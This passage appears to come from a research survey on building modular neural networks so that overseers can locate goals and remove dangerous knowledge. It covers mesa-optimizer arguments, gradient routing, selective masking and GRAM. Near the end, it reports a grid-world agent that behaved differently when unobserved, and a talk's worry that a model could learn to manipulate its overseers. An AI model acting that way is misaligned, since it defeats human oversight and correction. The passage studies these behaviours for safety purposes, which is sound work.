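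*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of networks that solve problems in ways people wouldn't. Image classifiers have recognized elephants by the texture of their hide instead of their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Texture and fingers are ordinary human concepts, so these examples don't refute the hypothesis, but they show that a network may use a different concept from the one its developers had in mind. A small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number using a Fourier transform is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

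### Separate wiring and separate jobs

Suppose training did produce cleanly separated wiring. An overseer would still need the separated parts to do different jobs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether they would by building the separation in. Their network had two groups of 100 neurons, densely connected inside, and each group saw one handwritten digit. The network had to output the first digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. If a fraction p of the possible connections between the groups exists, then

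Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which can't exceed 0.5.

They measured specialization in three ways. First, they passed each group's output through only five neurons and retrained only the last step, to see which digit the group could identify. Second, they found the 5% of the network's weights that best identified one digit and counted how many lay in each group. Third, they kept one digit the same, varied the other, and checked how similar the group's activity remained.

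On the first and last measures, specialization began to rise only when Q was above 0.49, where p is about 0.01 and each group sends the other about 100 of 10,000 possible connections. The measure based on weights rose earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. Most people would call a two-part network with a Q of 0.35 highly modular, yet its groups could have almost no specialization, and by the formula each sends the other nearly 1,800 connections. Even a very sparse link can carry decisive information, since in this task a single bit, whether a digit is odd or even, can determine the right answer.

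Their later paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same pattern in groups of 25 neurons and looked for other conditions that matter. The most important one for an overseer is that the environment's features are separable. When the two digits were often equal, the groups didn't specialize, because knowing one digit made the other much easier to guess. The groups specialized more when the two inputs were letters from separate sets.

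When both groups saw both digits, they specialized only if resources were scarce, with each group too small to recognize two digits on its own. When each group had its own output, one group often made most of the decisions and could identify both digits, while the other supplied context. This is arguably a division of labor, but not the one the researchers had designed the network to produce.

A group's function could also change while the network was running. When only one digit was visible, the group meant for the other digit started to specialize in the visible one. An overseer who had identified a goal module would therefore have to check later that it still held the goal.

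Separable features aren't enough by themselves either. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* reports on recurrent networks trained on a memory task with two independent channels. The units responded to mixtures of the two channels unless training explicitly reduced the information shared between two groups of units. All of these networks are small and their tasks are simple. But the tasks divide about as neatly as any task can, and a boundary between goals and knowledge is likely to be less neat.

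### The division a person would choose

Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019), in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, tested how often evolution divides a network the way a person has in mind. They evolved networks for performance alone or for performance plus one of three structural objectives: matching a division the user recommends, maximizing Q, or dividing the network differently from the rest of the population. They ran each version 50 times.

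To compare two divisions, they looked only at where the input or output units fall. One score, uniformity, measures whether units that belong together are in the same module. The other measures how well the network avoids conflicts, which are pairs of units that share a module but shouldn't. The distance between the divisions is

1 − (uniformity + conflict score) / 2

where 0 is a perfect match. On the retina task, suppose one left pixel has ended up with the right pixels. Seven of eight pixels are in the right place, so uniformity is 0.875. The stray pixel conflicts with each of the four right pixels, which is 4 of 16 possible conflicts and gives a conflict score of 0.75. The distance is about 0.19. A network with all eight pixels in one module has a distance of 0.5.

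On the AND version of the retina task, 92% of the best networks matched the left-right division when evolution rewarded that division, compared with 22% when it rewarded a high modularity score (Q). Rewarding modularity in general therefore produced modules, but in most runs they did not match the obvious left-right division.

The second task was to make a simulated six-legged robot walk as far as possible. There was no obvious way to divide this task, so Ellefsen and colleagues recommended grouping the outputs by type of joint movement. This division appeared in 42% of the networks rewarded for it and in none of those rewarded for a high Q. The two groups walked about equally well, and the networks rewarded for being different did significantly better than either. Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that another recommended division might have worked better.

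They also made a version of the retina task that doesn't divide into parts, by choosing 64 of the 256 images at random as targets. Rewarding the left-right division or a high Q then made performance worse than selecting for performance alone, so imposing a division that the task lacks seems to hurt performance.

For an overseer, separating goals from knowledge looks more like the robot task than the retina task. A person can say roughly what the division should be, but the division doesn't correspond to particular inputs or outputs. The distance measure can't yet handle this case because it would need to track units inside the network. It also compares only wiring, so even the 92% figure doesn't show that the modules did separate jobs.

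Another kind of pressure, competition between groups of neurons, produces modules that match human categories more often. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) reports that earlier attempts to penalize connections between preset groups did not reliably make them specialize. Its method instead makes the groups compete, so that only the group with the strongest activity stays on for each image. A penalty encourages a clear winner for each image and about equal use of all groups overall. On photographs from 100 classes, some groups came to respond mainly to dogs or to vehicles, and classes from the same broad category went to the same group about three times as often as chance predicts. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

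The competition had no access to the class labels, although the network was learning those labels at the same time. This is encouraging for an overseer who wants to separate kinds of content. But images of dogs look alike, so grouping images by appearance may be enough to explain the result. A network's goal isn't a separate kind of image, so competition between inputs would not obviously isolate it.

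The divisions in earlier experiments also followed distinctions in the inputs or outputs. Evolved retina networks separated left pixels from right ones, grid-world agents separated the axes of movement, and language models had neurons specialized for particular languages rather than academic subjects. Since a connection cost raised Q even on a task with no natural parts, some modules may not correspond to anything a person would name.

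The closest thing to a goal module is probably the small final part of Kashtan and Alon's circuits, which switched between AND and OR. It was a goal only in a limited sense, because it determined which function the circuit computed but did not represent an outcome that the circuit searched for ways to achieve.

### Training designed to isolate a goal

The AI Safety Camp team never worked out its agent experiment in detail, but the results above suggest what it would need. Suppose an agent moves through rooms with walls, locked doors, keys and lamps, and its goal at any time is to reach one kind of object. The developer wants the network to store this goal in one part and everything the agent knows about rooms and keys in another.

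The target, the layout of the rooms and the appearance of the objects all have to vary independently. As with simpler tasks, each target must last long enough for the agent to adapt, and the target shouldn't alternate between the same two options. The changes probably have to continue until the end of training.

The rules of the world have to stay fixed, including how the agent moves, what blocks it and which keys open which doors. Every goal also has to depend on these rules. Otherwise they aren't shared subproblems, and separating them from the goal has no advantage.

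The developer would then have to remove at least four correlations that could merge the goal with the agent's knowledge:

- Target and appearance. If every door is red, the agent may learn to seek red things.
- Target and room. If the target is a lamp in 90% of rooms with a blue floor and a door in 90% of the others, the agent can guess its goal from the floor and be right nine times out of ten.
- Target and route. If lamps are always on the right, a habit of turning right can replace the goal of reaching a lamp.
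- Target and skill. If only doors ever require a key, nothing in training favors storing knowledge of keys separately from the goal of reaching doors.

A developer can remove all four in a toy world by sampling everything at random. The last one will be very hard to remove outside toy worlds, because real goals require different knowledge. An agent that runs a warehouse and one that treats patients share some general skills, but most of what each needs to know is useless to the other.

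The developer also has to decide whether to tell the agent its goal. If the target is an extra input, the network doesn't need to store it, and an overseer can read it without interpretability research. But the overseer can't tell from the input whether the agent is actually pursuing that target. If the agent has to work out the target from its rewards, it must store the answer somewhere. This tests the hypothesis better but probably slows training.

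A more basic limitation is that varying the goal can isolate only the part of the goal that varies. Suppose the agent has to recharge its battery whatever its target is. Seeking out chargers then helps with every goal, so there is no reason for this tendency to end up in the part of the network that changes with the goal. An overseer could replace the target and leave the tendency in place without knowing it existed. No experiment has tested this, but it follows directly from the proposed mechanism. The gap is troubling because an overseer would particularly want to find tendencies to stay in operation and gather resources, which are useful for almost any goal.

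A good test of the finished agent would be to transplant the supposed goal module from a copy that is seeking lamps into a copy that is seeking doors. If the goal is separate, the second copy should start seeking lamps, including in rooms it has never seen, and should still use keys correctly.

#### A similar test in a small agent

*Searching for Goals* describes a similar experiment on a transformer with about 5 million parameters. The transformer had learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft, in the course of a billion steps. The agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters, and receives a reward for each new achievement.

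The researchers first looked for a representation of the agent's current goal. They trained linear classifiers to predict likely goals from the network's activity, and these did well. But classifiers given only the game's raw observations did about as well, because it is usually clear from the situation what to do next. Pushing the network's activity in the directions the first classifiers had learned did not make the agent pursue other goals.

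They then retrained copies of the agent, each with a single reward, such as one for killing cows, and copied the weights that had changed most into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the network, made the original as good at the new goal as the retrained copy. However, each goal had its own set of weights, and the network had no single place where any goal could be inserted. The researchers think they may only have strengthened particular reflexes, and they found no sign of long-term planning that one could redirect.

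This is some evidence against a goal module arising by default, but it doesn't test the design above. The agent's reward scheme stayed fixed throughout its original training, so the agent never had to adapt to a change of goal. The small size of the transplants is also less impressive than it looks, because the retraining heavily penalized weight changes and may have confined them to a few weights.

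### What a separate goal would reveal

If the agent from the red-door mazes kept its goal in a separate part, an overseer could check whether that part responds to red objects that aren't doors or to doors that aren't red.

Wentworth goes further in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and proposes that overseers set the objective themselves. They would find the network's internal concept for what they want, such as the user's intention, and the process that searches for plans, then make that concept the target of the search. The proposal relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis for its assumption that the network has a suitable concept, and it also assumes that the search process accepts different targets. Wentworth expects that overseers would need to repeat the procedure during training, before a half-formed search process could settle on a bad objective. They would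 still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system.

A little evidence supports parts of this picture. According to *Searching for Goals*, Mini and colleagues found that a maze-solving agent represented a feature imperfectly correlated with its intended goal, and that changing the representation changed the agent's behavior. Other researchers found that an agent given no explicit planning procedure had learned to plan by searching forward from the start and backward from the end, but its environment didn't allow them to test whether they could redirect the search. It is still an inference that a network would have a single search process with a target that overseers can read and replace.

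In the comments on Wentworth's proposal, the main disagreement is about heuristics, the rules of thumb that make a search fast enough to be useful. One commenter's example is the chess program Stockfish. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, most of its knowledge about promising moves would be useless, and its stored endgame solutions would have to be recomputed. The goal in such a system is also built into the heuristics throughout, so replacing only the target would leave a program that searches in the wrong places.

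Wentworth replies that heuristics usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination, and one can find it by ignoring the walls and solving the easier problem that remains. Dropping constraints works for many other problems too. Wentworth's claim seems right for navigation, but the commenter's point seems stronger for chess, because so much of the program's skill is specific to winning. The training design above would favor the kind of heuristics Wentworth describes, but only for the range of goals it includes. The Craftax agent's separate sets of weights for each goal fit the commenter's view somewhat better, though that agent may not have been searching at all.

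Another commenter asks which objective would count as the system's own. A planner may receive many targets during one task. For example, a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle may first require a route to Sacramento. Some other part of the system must choose these targets. Wentworth would replace only the outermost target, from which the others derive. This makes sense if such a target exists and is easy to distinguish from the rest. But an overseer who found the slot and read "reach Sacramento" would still not know what larger goal that served.

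### Whether the same training would favor mesa-optimizers

The training that might make a goal visible could also make an internal optimizer more likely. Hubinger and colleagues argue that diverse tasks favor learned search, because a network that searches can work out what to do in each new situation instead of relying on rules that must cover every situation in advance.

They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the environment has N kinds of task, each of which requires completely different behavior. Training can apply a total amount of optimization P, measured by how many times it halves the set of remaining options. It can spend some of this on a network that searches for itself. A network that applies an amount x of its own optimization to each task takes f(x) to produce, and the rest of P goes into tuning the network's behavior directly. Each kind of task then receives

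(P − f(x)) / N + x

because training has to divide the tuning among all N kinds, while the network can apply its full search to whichever one it faces.

To see the effect, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². The best choice of x then depends on N as follows.

| Kinds of task (N) | Search by the network (x) | Tuning per kind of task | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 2% |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 40% |
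| 20 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

However, modularly varying goals share subproblems, which breaks one of the model's assumptions. If half of the tuning helps with every goal and only the other half has to be divided among them, each goal receives at least half of the tuning. In the same example, the share from search then never rises above about 2%, however many goals there are. So varied goals don't necessarily favor search if ready-made skills can serve all of them.

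Wentworth would probably answer that planning is one of the things the goals share. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), he argues that training favors compact solutions, and that a single search process takes up less of a network than a separate routine for every problem. The process also has to accept different targets, because solving a large problem usually means calling the same process on smaller ones. The result would be a reusable planner with a replaceable target, which is both the structure the hopeful case relies on and a mesa-optimizer.

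The argument is plausible but so far rests on a chain of inferences. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Wentworth's post, doubts that training favors compactness in the required sense. Weight decay favors small weights, which is different from favoring a short description of what the network does. Vendrov still came to think internal search was more likely than before.

A connection cost might supply the missing pressure, since a network with fewer connections has a shorter description. Hubinger and colleagues list sparse connections among the constraints that push training toward simple solutions, and they expect simplicity to favor mesa-optimizers. Both pressures that might separate a goal from knowledge are therefore also on their list of conditions that might lead a network to have a goal of its own. To avoid mesa-optimizers, they suggest building many specialized systems, each with narrow tasks,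 instead of one general system. This is nearly the opposite of the training design above.

A connection cost could also have the opposite effect, depending on the type of network. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage search, and speculate that the smallest possible logic circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. In a network without loops, each step of a search needs its own connections, so a connection cost also penalizes longer searches. A recurrent network can reuse the same connections for every step, so a longer search doesn't increase the penalty. If this is right, connection costs are more likely to encourage learned search in recurrent agents than in networks that process each input once. Language models fall in between, because they process each word in a fixed number of steps but can reason for longer by writing more words.

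One could test much of this by training small agents with either a fixed goal or varied goals, each with and without a connection cost, and then checking for both internal planning and a separate goal. If varied goals produced a separate goal without a planner, the worry about mesa-optimizers would be weaker. If planning and a separate goal always appeared together, developers would have to decide whether being able to read a system's goal is worth having a system that plans.

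## Setting the boundary directly in training

When modules result from changing goals or connection costs, training determines where in the network they form. A developer who already knows which ability should be separate can instead assign it to a particular part of the network. The training program does this by canceling some of the weight changes that gradient descent would normally make. For example, a text about viruses could change only the weights set aside for virology. Deleting those weights after training should then remove most of what the network learned from such texts.

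### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed this idea into a general method with four steps:

1. The developer labels some of the training data by category and assigns each category to a region of the network.
2. The network processes every example in the normal way, with all its regions active.
3. The program works backward through the network to calculate how each weight should change. In a few chosen layers, it multiplies this learning signal by a number that depends on the example's category. The number is usually 1 inside the assigned region, which lets the signal through, and 0 outside it, which blocks the signal.
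4. After training, the developer can delete a region to remove the ability it holds.

Blocking updates isn't always enough to separate two categories, because what a network learns from one may also work for the other. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. A network trained on only half of the digits also compressed the other half well. To separate the halves, they routed digits 0–4 to 16 of the numbers and digits 5–9 to the other 16, and added an L1 penalty on all 32. They tested the separation by training a second network to reconstruct images from only the 16 numbers assigned to 5–9. It reproduced the digits 5–9, but for 0–4 it gave nearly the same image every time. The penalty is a cost on activity, so even this direct method relied partly on a general pressure.

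The most useful property of gradient routing is what Cloud and colleagues call absorption: a region also comes to handle related material that nobody labeled. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the word "California" to a single channel, but words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with it. They propose that the labeled examples build a useful feature in the region, which the network then also uses on unlabeled examples. This reduces the error on those examples, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the feature again.

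Absorption matters because a developer can rarely label everything. Data filtering, the obvious alternative to routing, leaves the labeled texts out of training, but the model still learns from every text that the labels missed. Cloud and colleagues compared the two methods on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. When only some of these tree stories were labeled, routing reduced the model's ability to predict them more than filtering did, although the routed model also became worse at the other stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering was harder to undo than routing. After correcting for the general damage to the routed model, they found that routing's removal was only about as robust as that of RMU, a method that makes a finished model "unlearn" a subject.

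Their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, gave a weaker result. They routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The error rose by 1.69 nats on biology texts relevant to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion did not initially harm biology more than ordinary text. They then retrained the model briefly on ordinary text, and after that on two of the biology texts to see how easily the knowledge came back. The error ended 0.18 nats above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. This small difference is evidence of some separation.

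### Selective gradient masking

Blocking the signal partway through a network has side effects. The signal also fails to reach earlier layers along that path, which disrupts learning there, while some shared weights still learn from the labeled texts. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid both problems by calculating the slope for every weight as usual and only then canceling the changes to weights outside the dedicated region. In their method, selective gradient masking, the label on a text determines what happens:

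- A text labeled as unwanted changes only the dedicated weights.
- A text labeled as safe passes through the network with the dedicated weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- An unlabeled text changes all the weights.

Their first test was to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They set aside 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer and one of its 32 attention heads, the components that move information between words. To measure how much Spanish escaped into the rest of the network, they defined

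leakage = (Spanish text that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabeled Spanish text)

where both amounts are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. It would be encouraging if this trend continued, but the range is narrow compared with the size of current models.

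Shilov and colleagues also tested the explanation for absorption. They took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it new text without masking, and measured how much each text would change each set of weights relative to their size. Spanish text would mainly change the dedicated weights, and English text would mainly change the others. This is fairly direct evidence that once a region has begun to specialize in a subject, further learning about that subject tends to happen there.

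In a second test, the team tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. This was more realistic because an automatic classifier supplied the labels and articles on other subjects also contain some biology. The team measured the damage as the share of computation saved by training an ordinary model only until it reached the same reduced performance. Masking removed the most biology, with damage of 99% compared with about 95% for filtering. It also removed a good deal of knowledge about medicine, chemistry and environmental science, where the damage was 38%, compared with 7% for a filter that removed only biology articles and 67% for one that also removed the related subjects.

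On general knowledge, masking did 5% worse than the ordinary model. Both filtered models did better than the ordinary model, by 10% and 15%, because they used the training time freed by filtering on general articles. The gap between masking and filtering is therefore larger than 5%.

Removal is only useful if it is hard to reverse, so Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on biology until it matched the ordinary model. The masked model needed 92 million tokens, the same as the model trained with the stricter filter, while a model treated with RMU needed 13 million. The masked model resisted retraining partly because it was slightly weaker in general. When they compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability, its recovery eventually looked like that of a model with the weaker filter. It still resisted retraining much better than the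 RMU model.

A developer might also want to keep the dedicated weights for trusted users, such as a vetted biology laboratory. The strictest version of masking works badly for this. Even with the dedicated weights in place, the model performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Letting biology texts change some of the shared weights reduced this problem, and deleting the dedicated weights still removed most of the biology knowledge.

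### Several subjects and larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method designed for this use, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), and tests it on much larger models. GRAM adds a small group of neurons for each subject to every layer, next to a large core that is always on. During training, a text about virology passes through both the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but it updates the core only with a set probability, which was one half in the main experiment. Raising this probability makes the model better at virology but makes the separation worse.

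The core can learn from half of the dangerous texts without acquiring much of the dangerous knowledge, probably because of absorption. The virology module is active whenever the core learns from such a text, so it reduces the error that the core would otherwise learn to correct.

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training steps an ordinary model needs to reach the same error) / (all of its training steps)

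An ordinary model scores 1. In a test on children's stories with four removable topics, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics that the developers kept and 0.94 on the core stories. Separately trained filtered models scored 0.96 on both. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65. A model can predict much of a story about a deadline without having seen one, so it is fairer to compare GRAM's 0.61 with the filtered model's score than to judge it alone.

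The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for specialized code. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on both the kept and the removed subjects. GRAM produced five combinations of abilities from one training run, while filtering needed a separate run for each. When the researchers took away half of the labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85.

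However, a simpler method did as well as GRAM when every label was present. It trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA, for each subject. GRAM was better when several subjects had to be active at once, because combining LoRAs lowered performance in every category. GRAM was also better when half the labels were missing. In that case, the LoRA method scored 0.85 on removed subjects, so it removed them no better than filtering did.

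The team then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models without virology fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on that subject. However, Roland and colleagues write on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above, and the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens to restore a subject. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

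According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed to the GRAM research as a promising way to make downloadable models safer, since a developer could delete the dangerous modules before release. But Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

### Letting training decide part of the boundary

Other methods fix some aspects of the division in advance and leave the rest to training. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, choose the number and size of the modules but not what goes into them. They divide the units of each layer into equal clusters, usually four, and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them:

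loss = prediction error − λC

where C is the sum of squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all squared weights. The division can be arbitrary because the units in a layer are interchangeable before training. In the linear copying network, C is 1 for the separated solution and 0.5 for the one rotated by 45 degrees, so this loss can distinguish two solutions that weight decay can't. The idea has predecessors. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already used a similar penalty with little loss of accuracy.

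Golechha and colleagues tested the clusters by switching off either one at a time or all but one. In a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, switching off one cluster sharply lowered accuracy on deer, and the network still recognized deer with only that cluster on. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test counts only how many deer the network labels correctly, so a cluster that labeled every image "deer" would get a perfect score. But the circuits for individual classes were clearly smaller with the clustering loss, and had 61% more weights on average without it.

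The largest model was GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, which the team trained further on Wikipedia text. They report that most predictions in the clustered model needed only one or two clusters, but their appendix describes counting the clusters that *fail* to make the right prediction alone. If only one of four fails, each of the other three can make the right prediction alone, so the clusters duplicate each other instead of specializing. Roland and colleagues cite the same paper as reporting no increase in task specialization. This method therefore seems better at producing separate wiring and small circuits than at separating abilities.

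A second approach is to reduce what two groups of units have in common. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, choose two groups in a small recurrent network and train it to do its task while minimizing the mutual information between them. Mutual information is how much knowing one group's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's:

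I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H is a measure of uncertainty. The researchers choose the number of groups and their members, and training determines what each group does. One task was to remember two independent bits, and the other was to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals. The networks performed well, and the groups' activity became clearly separate while their wiring became moderately so.

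Tomoda and colleagues also found that the activity separated before the wiring did, and inferred that specialization probably drives the change in structure. That order may just reflect the training, which acts directly on the groups' activity and only indirectly on their connections. They judged separation by correlations and weights, which are weaker evidence than an ablation. The penalty depends on a second neural network's estimate of the statistical link between the groups. If that network fails to detect a link, the groups can keep sharing information without a penalty.

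*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) lets the developer decide what each module should contain, while the training method decides which weights belong to it. Every training example has a domain label, such as code or law, and there is one module for each domain plus a shared one. The method divides the network into small groups of weights and compares the changes that each domain would make to each group. If all the domains would change a group in similar directions, the group moves toward the shared module. If one domain would change it much more than the others would, and in a different direction, the group moves toward that domain's module. Weights in a domain's module then learn mainly from that domain.

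Meng and colleagues tested this on a 160-million-parameter model and on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They removed one module at a time and compared the results with those for modules whose weights they had assigned at random.

| Model | Rise in error on the module's own domain | Rise in error on other domains | Rise on own domain, random modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
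| 8 billion | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| 32 billion | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.030 |

The damage is very selective but small. A rise of 0.156 nats means the 8-billion-parameter model still gave the correct next token about 86% of its earlier probability. Armstrong and colleagues raised the error more than ten times as much by disabling a model's neurons for a language or for code. The Qwen3 models had learned about all these domains before CORTEX began, so much of that knowledge probably lies outside the new modules. CORTEX beat the best competing method in 9 of 12 comparisons on standard tests and seems useful for organizing further training, but it is a poor way to remove dangerous knowledge.

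The shared module is important for keeping the domains separate. Without it, the 160-million-parameter model was less accurate, and removing a module did less selective damage in all six domains. This is probably because the specialized modules then have to learn the abilities that every domain needs. GRAM's core has a similar role.

### Comparing the methods

The table includes the general pressures for comparison. The entry for changing goals refers to the digit-pair experiment.

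| Method | Labels needed | What sets the boundary | Largest model | Cost in ability or computation | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing goals | None beyond the task | Training | Small image network | One or two runs learned nothing | No |
| Length penalty (Liu and colleagues; Soligo and colleagues) | None beyond the task | Training | Small networks | Agents lost 1% to 13% of reward | Yes |
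| Weight-sparse transformers | None beyond the task | Training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Yes, for single tasks |
| Clustered weights | None beyond the task | Developer sets the clusters, training their content | 124 million | None reported | Yes |
| Mutual information | None beyond the task | Developer sets the groups, training their content | Small recurrent networks | Performance stayed high | No, correlations and weights |
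| CORTEX | Domain of each example | Developer sets the content, training the location | 32 billion | None on average | Yes |
| Gradient routing | Some unwanted examples | Developer | 0.7 billion | Worse on other data | Yes, with relearning |
| Selective masking | Some unwanted and some safe examples | Developer | 254 million | 5% of computation on general knowledge | Yes, with relearning |
| GRAM | Subject of some examples | Developer | 5 billion | Small | Yes, with relearning |

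The methods that use labels have better evidence. Researchers have tested them on larger models and, in three cases, checked whether someone could restore the missing ability. The evidence is better partly because a label makes the test easy to define. If the developer has assigned virology to a module, researchers can delete that module and test the model on virology. With a length penalty, they first have to work out what each module does.

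### What a developer can label

These methods suit dangerous knowledge because it comes from texts that people or classifiers can recognize. The labels don't have to be complete, but it matters which ones are missing. In the Spanish and GRAM experiments, the researchers withheld labels at random, so the unlabeled texts resembled the labeled ones. A real classifier would tend to miss unusual or disguised texts, which a module may be less likely to absorb. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring because its labels came from a real classifier.

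Even perfect removal doesn't stop a model from learning the material again. A reader of Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning or work out missing knowledge. The reply was that the same question applies to data filtering, and that both would still help. Someone who wanted a model to work out a weapon from virology papers would have to supply a lot of text, which takes computation and which the developer could notice. This seems right for models that run on the developer's own servers, but less convincing for downloadable ones, because the developer can't see what people give them to read.

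An unknown objective is much harder to separate, because the developer has nothing to label. In the mazes where every door is red, each successful episode involves reaching both a door and something red, so no way of sorting the episodes would send the two objectives to different parts of the network. The developer would first have to suspect that color mattered and build mazes with blue doors, and could then simply reward the right behavior in them.

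Routing can still help when a developer knows about an unwanted objective but can't always detect it. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts, and wanted it to go only to diamonds. They could check and label the kind of target it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which targets they could check. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when someone could check and to go to nearby ghosts when nobody could. With routing, each labeled episode trained one of two modules, depending on which kind of target the agent had reached, and the unlabeled episodes trained the whole network. When the diamond module was then used alone, the agent mostly went to diamonds even when nobody could check. Routing worked to some extent with labels for only 1% of targets, and with 5% it did about as well as the other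 methods with six times as many labels.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to separating objectives, and a few labels are enough, again because of absorption. But the researchers knew both objectives in advance and built a module for each. They also note that removing a module won't always leave an agent that behaves sensibly.

Alex Turner, one of the paper's co-authors, described a more ambitious use in a talk, also called *Gradient Routing*. A model that helps with research might also learn to model human psychology and so become able to manipulate its overseers. Penalizing this ability could teach the model to hide it, so Turner would let it form but control where in the network it does. The proposal depends on finding texts that exercise the ability and on absorption extending from them to manipulation in general. This is a much larger step than the one from "California" to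 "Oregon", where absorption did extend.

A developer could also combine routing with the training design for isolating a goal. Every training episode can be labeled with the agent's target, so the training program could use the labels to route what the agent learns about each target to a part reserved for goals. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would probably be more reliable than waiting for such a part to form. But the label records the target that the developer assigned, which may not be what the agent is pursuing. The labels also wouldn't isolate a tendency that helps with every target, such as seeking out battery chargers.
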